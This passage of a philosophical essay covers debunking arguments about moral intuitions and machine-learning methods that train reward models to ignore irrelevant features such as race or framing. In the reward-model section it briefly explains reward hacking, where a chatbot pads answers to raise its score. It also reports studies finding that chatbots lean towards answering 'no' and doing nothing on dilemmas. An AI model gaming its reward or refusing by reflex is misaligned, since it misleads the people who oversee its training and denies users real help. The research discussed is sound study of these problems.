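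The judgments in the basis set are also moral intuitions, much like the discredited ones about Loop. Someone who learns that she sees some things wrongly has reason to wonder what else she is seeing wrongly. So a responsible debunker should investigate what produced the basis set and show that this process tracks moral truth. That requires another premise about which processes track moral truth, and further judgments about particular acts to support it. If those judgments also resemble the ones about Loop, they need checking too. Rini concludes that the debunker never acquires judgments she is entitled to use, and so never reaches the conclusion about Loop.

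Philosophers can't escape by claiming that their own intuitions are better, because, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman found, order influences theirs too.

In *Moral Disturbances*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Rini says that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick noticed a similar regress in psychological arguments against all moral judgments. Sidgwick thought that psychology might still discredit particular judgments and so help to settle a disagreement. Rini thinks that selective debunking faces the same regress. If she is right, a learner could not use Liao and colleagues' results to discount people's verdicts on Loop, and it might not be justified in discounting our judge's verdict either.

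### Arguments that avoid moral premises

Yeo tries to stop the regress at several points. For example, he claims that arguments like O'Neill's need no basis set because they criticise only our grasp of non-moral facts, though O'Neill assumes that pain matters morally.

*Quick Objections to Greene's Argument*, a set of lecture notes, describes another way to do without moral premises, which is to restate Greene's argument so that it relies only on the general limits of fast mental processes. If such processes handle unfamiliar problems badly, we can distrust them on unfamiliar moral problems without first deciding whether personal force matters. On this view, Rini's regress does not affect the restated argument because it contains no specific moral judgments for her to question.

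But anyone who argues this way still has to assume that morality resembles the subjects where researchers have tested fast processes. We know people's quick guesses about physics are often wrong because we can check them against measurements. If right and wrong depended partly on our immediate reactions, as some philosophers believe, quick reactions to a new moral problem might be a good guide to it. Yeo concedes that any debunking argument must make some contestable assumption about what morality is like.

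### Is the premise about order a conceptual truth?

Yeo accepts that Liao and colleagues need a premise about moral truth, but he denies that they can get it only by generalising from particular acts. Anyone who understands what morality is may find it obvious that what you ought to do doesn't depend on when somebody reads about it. We could also appeal to supervenience, the principle that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If one lie is wrong and another is not, something else about them must differ, such as why the person lied. Loop describes the same people and the same tracks whether we read it first or second, so a verdict on it cannot be true in one order and false in the other.

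Rini denies that the premise is obvious. She argues that moral truth could conceivably depend on order, because other kinds of truth may do so, such as the truth of claims about what would have happened. Suppose I say, "If I had struck this match, it would have lit. But if I had struck it and it had been wet, it would not have lit." Both claims sound true. If I reverse the order, the claim that the match would have lit no longer sounds right. So, Rini argues, the concept of truth does not rule out this kind of dependence, and we reject it in ethics only because of what we think about particular acts.

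Yeo finds the comparison weak. Rini admits that philosophers disagree about whether the order changes what is true or only what is appropriate to say. Morality is also more like prudence or chess, and nobody thinks a chess move gets better because an observer has just looked at a different position.

He adds that we don't treat the premise about order like an ordinary generalisation, such as the claim that only pleasure is morally valuable. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank, and people who would refuse to plug in usually become less confident in that claim. But when we find that somebody's moral verdicts change with order, we conclude that the person made a mistake, and we don't become less confident that the truth stays the same whatever the order.

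This shows how firmly we hold the premise, but not why. Most people would be equally unmoved by an alleged counterexample to the claim that torturing children for fun is wrong, which is certainly a moral judgment. Even so, Yeo has the stronger argument. The regress starts only if order might conceivably matter and judgments about particular acts are our only reason for thinking that it doesn't. Supervenience seems to be another reason. An extreme relativist, who thinks that an act is wrong for you whenever you currently judge it wrong, could resist both. But on that view nobody's moral judgments are ever mistaken, so there are no mistakes to diagnose.

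Yeo also uses the cat example against Rini. Suppose a red box and a green box hold a spider and a ball of dust, but you don't know which holds which. The cat looks into both boxes many times and pounces on each half the time. You can conclude that it is bad at recognising spiders, because it is right only half the time wherever the spider is. You need to know only that the spider and the dust have not changed places. Similarly, the debunker needs to know only that the moral truth about Loop stays the same while people's verdicts change.

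Stable moral judgments may be consistently wrong, so their stability alone doesn't show whether they respond to morally relevant features or to something else.

### A basis set without the same flaw

Even if the debunkers do need judgments about particular acts, Yeo doubts that discrediting the intuitions about Loop gives us reason to distrust the judgments they need. The debunkers could use judgments about keeping promises, which need not involve killing anybody. Rini replies that they are attacking so many judgments that some will probably resemble the ones they rely on. Yeo answers that we should compare the judgments themselves instead of counting them, because even a thousand unreliable judgments about trolleys might be little evidence that judgments about promises are unreliable.

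It also matters what we suspect is wrong with the basis set. If we suspect that order influences it too, researchers can test for that. Rini says there is no evidence that any moral process passes its own test, but Yeo cites an experiment in *Order effects in moral judgment* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012) in which people's verdicts on Push stayed the same in every order. Those verdicts could serve as a basis set. If we suspect only that the basis set might be wrong in some unspecified way, Yeo thinks this is ordinary scepticism, which applies to nearly everything we believe. We don't have to prove that the basis set is faultless before using it to test other judgments.

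However, the experiment on Push provides less support than Yeo suggests. Someone who believed that moral truth changes with order would expect good moral judgments to change with it, and would therefore see the stable verdicts as faulty. So the experiment supports the basis set only for people who already accept the premise about order.

Wiegmann and colleagues argue that the order of cases changes only judgments of acts that people normally consider acceptable, and only immediately after they have judged another act unacceptable. If so, a learner that kept only the judgments unaffected by order would keep people's condemnations and discard many of their permissions. It would end up with a stricter morality than theirs, even though nobody had shown that they were too lenient.

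### If the regress continues

Yeo also argues that debunking can work even if the regress never ends, because doubt may weaken as it passes from one judgment to the next. He describes this with three numbers between 0 and 1:

- D is how strongly the premise about order counts against the intuitions about Loop.
- S is how strongly doubts about those intuitions spread to the basis set.
- B is how strongly the basis set supports the premise about order.

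Suppose our justification for the premise rises by 0.1. Our justification for trusting the intuitions about Loop then falls by 0.1 × D, and our justification for the basis set falls by 0.1 × D × S. This lowers our justification for the premise by 0.1 × D × S × B. If D is 0.5, S is 0.7 and B is 1, the premise loses 0.035 of the 0.1 it gained and keeps 0.065. Yeo points out that it would lose the whole gain only if all three numbers were 1.

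Even this concedes too much to Rini. Once the premise loses some support, it counts less against the intuitions about Loop. They then cast less doubt on the basis set, and the premise regains a little support. If we follow these adjustments until all the changes are consistent with one another, the premise keeps 0.1 / (1 + D × S × B), which is about 0.074 in the example and 0.05 if all three numbers are 1. So on these assumptions the premise keeps at least half of what it gained.

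Nobody can measure justification in such units. The calculation also assumes that the premise already has some justification, and Rini doubts that debunkers can justify it at all.

Yeo has another reply that does not depend on the numbers, which is that debunking can expose a conflict within our own views. We believe that order makes no moral difference, but our intuitions about Loop change with order. We cannot go on trusting both, whatever happens to the regress. Yeo tentatively proposes that debunking succeeds when we have more justification for the basis set than for the judgments under attack, and enough in absolute terms. He does not say how much is enough.

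Understood this way, Yeo and Rini are closer than they first appear. Rini tells Marshall that science can help people apply standards they already hold. Someone who wants to reason without emotion, like Mr Spock, should reconsider a line of thought if a brain scan shows that it involved strong emotion. But he can't use the scan against Rini, who never agreed that emotion is a bad influence. Likewise, our judge can use evidence of bias to correct herself if she believes that race is irrelevant, but a judge who thought that race did matter could dismiss that evidence.

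### Testing judgments of relevance

A learner that follows Yeo's proposal needs to know how good the judgments in its basis set are. Two sets of experiments test some judgments of this kind. They concern the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory that we can't be certain what we ought to do overall but can know which facts count for or against an act. For example, the fact that an act would break a promise counts against it. Philip Stratton-Lake predicted that framing would not influence such judgments. He found it hard to imagine anyone denying that the killing of an innocent person counts against an act, even if they thought the act right on balance.

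*Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?* (Andow 2019) reports six experiments on this question. In most of them, British participants read trolley cases and said how far they agreed that the bystander's death counted against acting, or that saving the five counted in favour. Whether the person in the story was "Abigail" or "you" made no reliable difference, but some other changes had an effect. In a version of the disease problem, 92% agreed that 400 people dying counted against the sure option, while 74% agreed that 400 people not being saved did. In the experiment with the clearest trolley question, 93% of those who read Switch first agreed that saving five people was a reason to turn the trolley, compared with 75% of those who had just read about pushing a man off a bridge.

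Andow describes most of the effects as small and thinks critics of these intuitions now have to produce better evidence against them. But he was troubled that about 6% to 40% of people rejected the supposedly obvious statements. In one experiment, about one person in five treated the same fact differently in two cases, for instance by saying that the bystander's death counted against pushing him but not against turning the trolley.

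Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that many people in Andow's experiments had misunderstood the question. When asked whether saving five lives counts in favour of pushing a man to his death, some may have thought they were being asked whether to push him. Dabbagh repeated two of the experiments with about 400 people each. Some participants saw the original wording. The others first said what the person in the story should do, and then considered each fact "on its own".

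| Result | Original wording | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the statements, first experiment | 70% | 90% |
| Agreed with the statements, second experiment | 66% | 87% |
| Treated the same fact differently in two cases, first experiment | 23% | 10% |
| Treated the same fact differently in two cases, second experiment | 26% | 12% |
| Agreed that saving five favours turning the trolley, reading Switch first | 91% | 95% |
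| Agreed that saving five favours turning the trolley, after reading about pushing | 62% | 93% |

About 90% of participants also solved a simple puzzle about which of three people was shortest, so some of the remaining disagreement may come from carelessness.

Dabbagh changed several things, so we can't tell which mattered. The new wording also described the bystander's death as "a negative aspect" of the act, which hints at the expected answer. And participants could only agree or disagree, so the experiment could not detect small drops in confidence. But the effect of order on the statement about saving five in Switch fell from 29 percentage points to 2, which suggests that much of the instability came from the question.

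This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who needs a basis set. But both researchers asked about killing and saving people, which are among the most obviously relevant factors. They did not ask whether race affects guilt or whether order affects moral truth. Andow suspects that people's judgments would be less stable where relevance is less obvious, and a learner would most need help in those cases.

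### Three kinds of presupposition

The moral assumptions behind a diagnosis can be more or less demanding. Formal constraints, such as supervenience and the principle that the same act cannot be both right and wrong, are the least demanding. They hold whatever morality requires. Widely shared judgments of relevance, such as that race does not affect guilt, are more demanding. These are substantive moral claims, but people on both sides of most moral disputes accept them. The most demanding assumptions are contested judgments, such as that it makes no moral difference whether we kill someone as a means or as a side effect.

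Formal constraints cannot show that racial bias is a mistake. Supervenience requires some non-moral difference between the two boys if they deserve different sentences, and they differ in race. The philosopher R. M. Hare hoped for more from the requirement that moral judgments be universal, applying to everyone in the same circumstances, including oneself, but he admitted that a fanatical Nazi could meet it if he sincerely wanted to be killed if he turned out to be Jewish.

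The table gives an example of each kind of assumption for each diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Formal constraint | Widely shared judgment | Contested judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment responds to something irrelevant | The order of the cases does not change what is right | Race does not affect guilt | Killing as a means is no worse than killing as a side effect |
| The judgment rests on a false factual belief | None that picks out which facts matter | Whether someone is in pain matters | An animal's pain matters as much as a person's |
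| The judgment conflicts with another | The same act cannot be both right and wrong | Saving more people is better if nobody else loses | A distant famine and a nearby pond create the same duty |

A diagnosis that uses only a formal constraint can often show that someone has made a mistake, but seldom which judgment is mistaken. To decide how to correct the mistake, the learner usually has to move to the right in the table.

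When a judgment is contested, the learner risks assuming what it wanted to find out. If it discounts every verdict that treats killing as a means differently from killing as a side effect, the remaining verdicts will favour consequentialism, but only because it has already removed much of the opposing evidence. Berker similarly worries that Greene can clear consequentialist judgments of suspicion only by assuming that the factors those judgments leave out are irrelevant. The learner would do better to analyse the data twice, once assuming that the means/side-effect distinction matters and once assuming that it doesn't, and keep both sets of results.

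What counts as contested also changes over time. In 1850 many Americans denied that race was irrelevant to what people deserved. A learner that only counted opinions among judges and legislators would have classed this premise as contested, or rejected it. Agreement is therefore only one reason to trust a premise. In this case we also know that many who denied the premise relied on false beliefs about Black people, and that many profited from slavery.

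### Boyd's comparison with science

The naturalist moral realist Richard Boyd argues in his 1988 essay *How to Be a Moral Realist* that relying on earlier beliefs does not put ethics in a worse position than science. He argues that scientists depend on theory at every stage, including when they observe and measure. Someone who reads a voltmeter, for example, relies on a theory of electricity. Scientists also use their theories to design experiments and decide which rival explanations to test. Boyd thinks this works because the earlier theories were approximately true, so they helped scientists build better instruments, which then exposed mistakes in the theories.

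We can use a rough source of evidence to justify an instrument that later reveals some of that source's errors. The thermometer is a simple example. People first judged heat by touch, and they had reason to trust early thermometers partly because the readings mostly agreed with what they felt. But thermometers can also correct touch. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in the same lukewarm bowl, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, even though a thermometer shows a single temperature.

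Boyd thinks moral knowledge can grow in the same way, with intuitions serving as observations and reflective equilibrium as the scientific method. This requires a roughly correct starting point. On his view, goodness consists in what meets important human needs, including those for food, health, friendship and cooperation. People have always known something about these needs and have learned more from living under different social arrangements.

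Critics object that ethics has nothing comparable to a successful prediction. A good thermometer gives the same reading in melting ice whatever anyone expects. Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that when a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, the best explanation of what she sees may include a real proton. But he thought that if someone sees children setting fire to a cat and judges it wrong, we can explain her judgment by her upbringing and psychology, without supposing that the act really is wrong.

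The seriousness of this objection depends on what moral facts are. *No need to get up from the armchair* (Baras 2020) discusses realists who think that moral facts are quite unlike natural facts and, typically, that they cause nothing. Such realists can test moral judgments only against moral judgments. Baras remarks that our moral judgments trivially agree with themselves, so these realists could not learn from any experiment how often the judgments are correct. Naturalists may be better off. If moral truths are truths about what promotes cooperation, as Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser propose, researchers can investigate them with models and experiments.

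An experiment can show that a rule promotes cooperation without showing that the rule is right, since slave owners can cooperate efficiently with one another. The naturalist has independent checks only after deciding what to measure, and that decision needs a moral justification. Boyd could reply that chemists did something similar when they identified water with H₂O, and that the identification was justified by how much it explained. However, the chemists already agreed about which liquids were samples of water, whereas people who disagree about morality often disagree about which acts are examples of wrongdoing.

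The comparison is most convincing when a modest moral premise determines which observations are relevant. In the Ramadan study, for example, the premise was that punishing people is wrong when it does no good, which made reoffending rates relevant. That premise still comes from moral judgment, but it does not determine what the rates will be.

### Vicious circles and gradual improvement

Using moral judgments to correct moral judgments is viciously circular if the procedure would confirm whatever judgments we started with. If our judge checks each sentence by asking herself whether it seems right, every sentence will pass. The procedure is useful if its results can conflict with those initial judgments, as they do when she believes race is irrelevant and then finds that it has influenced her sentencing.

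A learner can sometimes work out how reliable people are without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose three judges, A, B and C, each decide whether many defendants deserve punishment. Assume that each judge is equally accurate about the guilty and the innocent, and that their errors are independent. Let a be the proportion of cases that A gets right, and b the proportion that B gets right. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

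rate of agreement between A and B = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

We can rearrange this as:

2 × rate of agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of cases, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left-hand side is then 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64. So A is right 90% of the time, B 80%, and C 70%. The learner can then give A's verdicts the most weight, even though it didn't know at the start which judge was best.

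However, the equations have another solution, in which A is right 10% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, and it gives exactly the same pattern of agreement. The learner cannot tell whether A is the best judge or the worst unless it assumes that at least one of the judges is right more often than not. That assumption is much weaker than assuming a list of correct verdicts, but it is still an assumption about how well people judge morality.

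The calculation also fails if the judges share a bias, because their errors are then not independent. Three judges who always made the same mistakes would agree about everything, and the learner would conclude that they were perfect. The learner could discover a shared racial bias by giving them files that differ only in race, provided it had the premise that race is irrelevant. If the judges reject racial discrimination in general but practise it in particular cases, the learner might get that premise from their general judgment and use it to correct their particular ones.

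If the judges also defended racial discrimination as a principle, no inconsistency would expose the bias. Unless the principle rested on false factual beliefs, the learner would need moral judgments from people who did not share the prejudice, such as its victims.

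## Training models to ignore irrelevant features of human labels

Suppose a learner accepts that race is irrelevant to guilt, but its labels come from people whose verdicts were influenced by race. It could discount those labels, as we did with the biased judge's verdicts. Another approach, developed by machine learning researchers, is to train a model to give the same output when the irrelevant feature changes, even though the human labels change with it.

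### How a reward model picks up what sways raters

Companies that build chatbots often train them with a reward model, a model that learns from human preferences to score another model's answers. Raters read a question with two answers and choose the better one. The reward model gives the answers scores, s₁ and s₂. The usual assumption, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is that the scores predict the raters' choices as follows:

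P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if the first answer scores one point higher. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the raters' actual choices as well as possible. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

The model learns whatever predicts the raters' choices, even if it is a bad reason for them. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The model fits their choices best if it scores the longer answer 0.41 points higher, which is the natural logarithm of 60/40. A chatbot can then raise its score by padding every answer, which researchers call reward hacking. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives length and formatting as typical causes.

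Moral labels can go wrong in the same way. For example, raters comparing a harsh and a lenient answer about what a young burglar deserves might prefer the harsh one 55% of the time if he is Black and 45% of the time if he is White. A reward model trained on these preferences will score the harsh answer slightly above the lenient one for Black boys and slightly below it for White boys. A chatbot that always gave the highest-scoring answer would be harsh to every Black boy and lenient to every White boy, turning the raters' difference of 10 percentage points into one of 100. Companies usually limit how far this training can change a chatbot, which makes such an extreme result unlikely, but training can still exaggerate a small bias.

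### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what it means for a model to ignore a feature. Let z be a value of the feature, such as "Black" or "White", and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if the feature had that value. A model f is counterfactually invariant to the feature if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

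So a model that scores case files is invariant to race if each file would have received the same score had the boy's race been different and everything that did not depend on it stayed the same.

We rarely have both versions of a text, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what invariance implies for ordinary data, which has only one version of each text. They found that the right statistical test depends on whether the text caused the label or the label caused the text.

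Suppose first that raters read case files and decide who deserves prison, so the text causes the label. Half of the files mention a knife, and a coin toss decided each boy's race. The raters choose prison for every boy with a knife and for the Black boys without one. A model that ignores race and responds only to the knife will give Black and White boys the same scores on average. The correct test is therefore whether the scores are independent of race across all the files.

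Comparing only the boys whom the raters condemned would be a mistake. All the White boys in that group had knives, but only half of the Black boys did. Because the model ignored race, it would score the White boys higher on average and so fail the test.

Now suppose that people judge someone's behaviour and then write an account of it, so the label causes the text. The writers condemn 60% of the men they describe and 30% of the women. A model that ignores gender but always recovers the writer's verdict will produce the same percentages. Comparing the overall rates for men and women would wrongly suggest that the model was biased, so we should compare only accounts in which the writers reached the same verdict.

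Researchers on algorithmic fairness call the first test demographic parity and the second equalized odds. Veitch and colleagues turn each into a penalty that grows as the two groups' scores move apart, which developers can add during training. But a developer has to know how the data arose to choose the right penalty. Demographic parity can also fail if the way the texts were selected links the feature to the label, for instance if only convictions that led to an appeal were kept.

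The tests can show that a model is not invariant, but they can't prove that it is, because errors in different kinds of cases may cancel out. A model that is too harsh to Black defendants in burglary cases and too lenient to them in fraud cases could still pass the correct test.

### An invariant answer to the disease problem

In the disease problem, 72% of people chose the sure option when they read about lives saved, and 22% when they read about deaths. Suppose we train a model to predict the share of people who choose that option, using equal numbers of labels under each wording. Without any constraint, the model will predict 72% for the first wording and 22% for the second.

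If we force the model to give a single prediction, p, and train it to minimise the squared error, it will minimise

(p − 0.72)² + (p − 0.22)²

The lowest value is at the mean, so the model predicts 47%. It is now consistent, but we have no reason to think 47% is closer to the truth about which program is better. A model that always predicted 72%, or always predicted 22%, would be just as consistent.

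The 47% also depends on the share of labels we collected under each wording. If 90% of them had come from people who read about lives saved, the model would have predicted 67%. If the model recommends whichever program it predicts most people would choose, it will recommend the sure option when more than 56% of the labels came from the wording about lives saved, and the gamble when fewer did. Users can no longer change the recommendation by rephrasing the question, but we have already influenced it by choosing how often to use each wording.

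Developers often use a penalty instead of forcing the two predictions to be equal. Let a be the prediction for the wording about lives saved and b the prediction for the wording about deaths. The model might then minimise

½(a − 0.72)² + ½(b − 0.22)² + λ(a − b)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The difference between the predictions shrinks from 0.5 to 0.5 / (1 + 4λ). If λ is 1, the model predicts 52% and 42%. The difference is only a fifth of what it was, but the predictions are still on opposite sides of 50%, so the recommendation still depends on the wording.

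The same problem arises with racial bias. We imagined a judge who condemns 20% of innocent White defendants and 45% of innocent Black ones. A model trained on equal numbers of her verdicts about each group, and forced to ignore race, would condemn 32.5% of innocent defendants of either race, which is better for Black defendants but worse for White ones. If we had reason to trust her verdicts on White defendants more, we could train the model on those alone and apply it to everyone. That model would condemn only 20% of innocent defendants, but the demand for invariance gives us no reason to prefer it.

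An invariant model also predicts the original labels less accurately. In the disease problem, requiring the model to give the same answer under both wordings raises its average squared error by 0.0625. A developer who picked the model that best matched new human labels, half of them collected under each wording, would therefore pick the one that reproduces the framing effect.

### Three recent training methods

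Researchers can use counterfactual data augmentation instead of relying on statistical tests, which means writing the missing version of a text and training the model on both. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) describes an early automatic version that replaced important words with their opposites and reversed the label. The added examples improved accuracy by 12% to 25% on texts that people had altered. Moral verdicts are less simple, because replacing "lied" with "told the truth" does not always turn a wrong act into a right one, and would make the act worse in the case of the grandmother who lied to the soldiers.

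Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, uses a language model to list the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of those respects. The reward model learns to score the better version of each pair higher.

A rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, so the reward model could still learn to reward length. To prevent this, Crome also puts the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them as a tie. Neither answers the question, so their differences in length and style should not matter. For a tie, the training minimises

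−½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores and σ(d) is the probability from the Bradley–Terry formula. This penalty is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by two points.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's internal structure instead. Its method, CausalRM, divides the model's numerical representation of an answer into two parts, one meant to contain what matters and one meant to contain everything else. Only the first part affects the score. A second predictor learns to predict raters' preferences from the other part, while training changes that part to make those predictions less accurate. The model must also reconstruct the original representation from the two parts, so it cannot discard information.

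To test the method, Yang and colleagues added an irrelevant phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", to the start of 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred answer 94% of the time. In the test data, they added the phrase to preferred and rejected answers equally often. The standard model's accuracy was 11.4 percentage points lower than when it was trained on the original data, while CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower.

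However, the method has no independent way to distinguish a good reason from a common bias. Its training objective rewards the first part, which is supposed to contain what matters, for predicting what raters prefer. If nearly all raters are harsher to Black defendants, race helps predict their preferences, so information about race may end up in that part.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, measure during training how much the reward model relies on surface features. They change the formatting, tone or wording of the answer that the rater preferred, without meaning to change its content, and compare its lead over the rejected answer before and after. The larger the change, the less weight the training gives to that rater's choice:

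weight = the larger of 0.1 and 1 − sensitivity

The sensitivity is the average change in the lead, plus a penalty if the rejected answer moves ahead. For example, if removing the bullet points reduces a lead of 0.8 to 0.3, the sensitivity is 0.5 and the label counts half as much. Liu and colleagues recalculate the weights as the model changes. When they calculated the weights only once, before training, the model did worse than one with no correction.

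The table shows one of the better results for each method.

| Method | Training labels | Test | Standard reward model | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crome | General preferences between chatbot answers | RewardBench, a collection of questions about chat, safety and reasoning | 81.2% | 87.8% |
| CausalRM | Preferences for helpful and harmless dialogue | Dialogue with the planted phrase | 59.2% | 70.6% |
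| DynaCF | General preferences between chatbot answers | The hardest pairs in RM-Bench, where style is a poor guide to quality | 41.3% | 50.0% |

Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. On RM-Bench, a model picks the better of two answers, so guessing would score 50%. DynaCF stopped the smaller of two reward models from being systematically misled by style, but did not make it good at recognising quality. It raised the larger model's score from 49.8% to 54.4%. Crome improved the average on RewardBench, but with some models it did worse than an earlier method on difficult chat questions. Its accuracy also fell by about 20% on reworded material, compared with about 22% for the earlier method.

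None of the three studies trained a reward model on moral verdicts. The closest they come is safety questions, such as whether to help with a harmful request, and Crome and DynaCF both did well on those. But even if a model ignores bullet points in safety questions, its verdicts about guilt may still depend on race.

### Biases in language models' moral answers

Studies of finished chatbots' answers provide better evidence about moral judgment. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good. In dilemmas between following a moral rule and producing better results, they had a stronger omission bias, meaning they favoured doing nothing more often than people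 did.

In another experiment, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Such a model might say "no" when a user asks whether to report a colleague, and "no" again when the user asks whether to keep quiet. People did not show this bias. In a further experiment, with 491 people, the researchers found both biases in the models' answers to everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

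Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that the biases probably come from this fine-tuning. As 404 Media reports, they warn that the intuitions of laypeople and developers may be a poor guide to building a moral AI. The experiment does not show whether a reward model was responsible. But the models cannot simply have copied the bias towards "no" from people's answers to moral questions, because people did not have that bias. For example, raters may have preferred cautious answers in general, and training may have turned this preference into a habit of saying "no".

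The habit also appears outside moral questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, as people sometimes do in surveys. It found that they tend to answer "no", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) examines what LLMs respond to when they answer moral questions. A model might answer "yes" to "Do you approve?" because it tends to use the word "yes", to pick the first option, or to affirm whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these influences by varying the question, the order of the options and the labels in 1.35 million trials with ten models and 20 dilemmas. Each influence was scored from −1 to +1, where 0 means no influence.

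Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had an overall bias of −0.91, of which the words "yes" and "no" accounted for −0.70 and the order of the options for −0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna had an overall bias of only −0.08, so it would have passed an ordinary test in which researchers ask the question both ways. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, he found a tendency of +0.42 to affirm what the question proposed. So a model can seem invariant in one format but have a large bias in another.

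Huang also had the models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the answers. The classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time, and their classifications mostly matched the models' ratings of how acceptable each act was. Some of what looks like inconsistent moral judgment may therefore come from asking yes/no questions, which researchers could avoid without retraining the models. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also reports that it remains uncertain whether framing effects in general are larger in language models than in people.

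### Rewarding consistency in moral arguments

The most direct attempt to apply these ideas to moral judgment used no human labels for training. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and had a small language model write eight arguments about each from an assigned viewpoint, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared every pair of arguments twice, in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, they counted the pair as a tie. They then trained the model to write arguments like the winners.

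| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with the narrator whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted a user's questionable way of framing a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became less sensitive to order but no better at the other tasks. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that it learned to reach a definite verdict, and that the easiest way to do this is to accept the premises in the user's question. The consistency did not extend to comparing arguments that people had written, where the model's preference changed with the order 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training.

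The result comes from one small model, and choosing the moral of a fable is a limited test of moral judgment. But it still gives developers good reason not to treat a fall in order effects as proof of better judgment. The second row of the table also describes an inconsistency, since the two parties to a quarrel cannot both be entirely in the right. The training barely reduced it.

### When rewriting changes too much

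Training on altered texts works only if the alterations change nothing else that matters. Srivastava and colleagues tried labelling an answer and its paraphrase as a tie, but warn that paraphrasing can accidentally change the content. Liu and colleagues use fixed rules instead of free rewriting and check that numbers in mathematical answers stay the same, but they admit that some edits may still remove useful information.

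Moral cases make this harder because small details of wording can matter. Suppose a developer wants a model to ignore emotional language, and rewrites a defendant's statement, "I'm so sorry, I never meant to hurt her", as "The defendant regrets the injury". The new version is calmer, but it omits his claim that he never meant to hurt her. A model trained to treat the two statements alike would learn to ignore intention.

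Even changing one word may change what a reader can reasonably infer. We saw that a name can suggest income or neighbourhood as well as race. If the developer changes "Black" to "White" in a story about a man the police stop for the fifth time that month, the reader may look for a different explanation of the stops. Under Veitch and colleagues' definition, whatever else in the story depends on the man's race could change too. For example, the police might have stopped a White man only once. Writing that version is much harder than replacing a word, because the developer would have to know how race affects policing.

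### Features that matter only sometimes

Race does not affect whether someone is guilty of burglary. But suppose a city once refused housing loans to Black families and now wants to compensate them. A model that gave the same answer whatever the applicant's race could not identify the families the city had wronged.

The developer could require the model to ignore race only on questions about guilt, but would then have to separate those questions from others, and many cases raise both kinds. A court might ask both whether a man assaulted a police officer and whether years of racial harassment reduce his blame. The developer could instead write the relevant history into every file, stating which families the city refused. The model could then respond to the refusal and ignore race itself. This is often better, but many files lack the necessary information.

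Researchers have found the same difficulty in medicine. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* describes pairs of questions that differed in the patient's identity. Graders judged that the answers should not differ in 91% of the pairs. A model trained to always give identical answers would therefore have been wrong on the other 9%.

People may also disagree about whether a difference is a bias. Xu, Zhu and Yan gave nine models dilemmas involving people with different protected attributes, in 50,400 trials. All nine showed preferences between groups, and the open-source models favoured marginalised groups more strongly than the others did. Someone who thinks each person should have an equal chance of help will want to remove this preference, while someone who thinks past disadvantage strengthens a person's claim may want to keep some of it.

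Even the narrator's point of view might matter. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) altered 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the models' verdicts survived small changes to the text but reversed when the point of view changed. Some of these reversals are surely mistakes. But people telling their own story tend to leave out what makes them look bad, so a reader might reasonably trust the same account less when it comes from the person accused.

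### Biases that nobody listed

Developers can train a model to ignore a feature only if they or their method can identify it. Crome is designed to avoid this problem by listing relevant features instead of irrelevant ones. For moral judgments, this would mean asking a language model which attributes of a case affect what someone deserves. If its list included harm and intention but left out whether someone had threatened the defendant, the method would produce no examples to teach the reward model that threats matter.

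In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) search for features that affect an answer's score, without specifying those features in advance. They train a language model to compare a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and propose features that explain the difference. A proposal passes if adding the feature to the low-scoring answer raises its score and removing it from the high-scoring answer lowers its score. In one set of experiments, training the model on these test results increased the share of proposals that passed from 32% to 48%.

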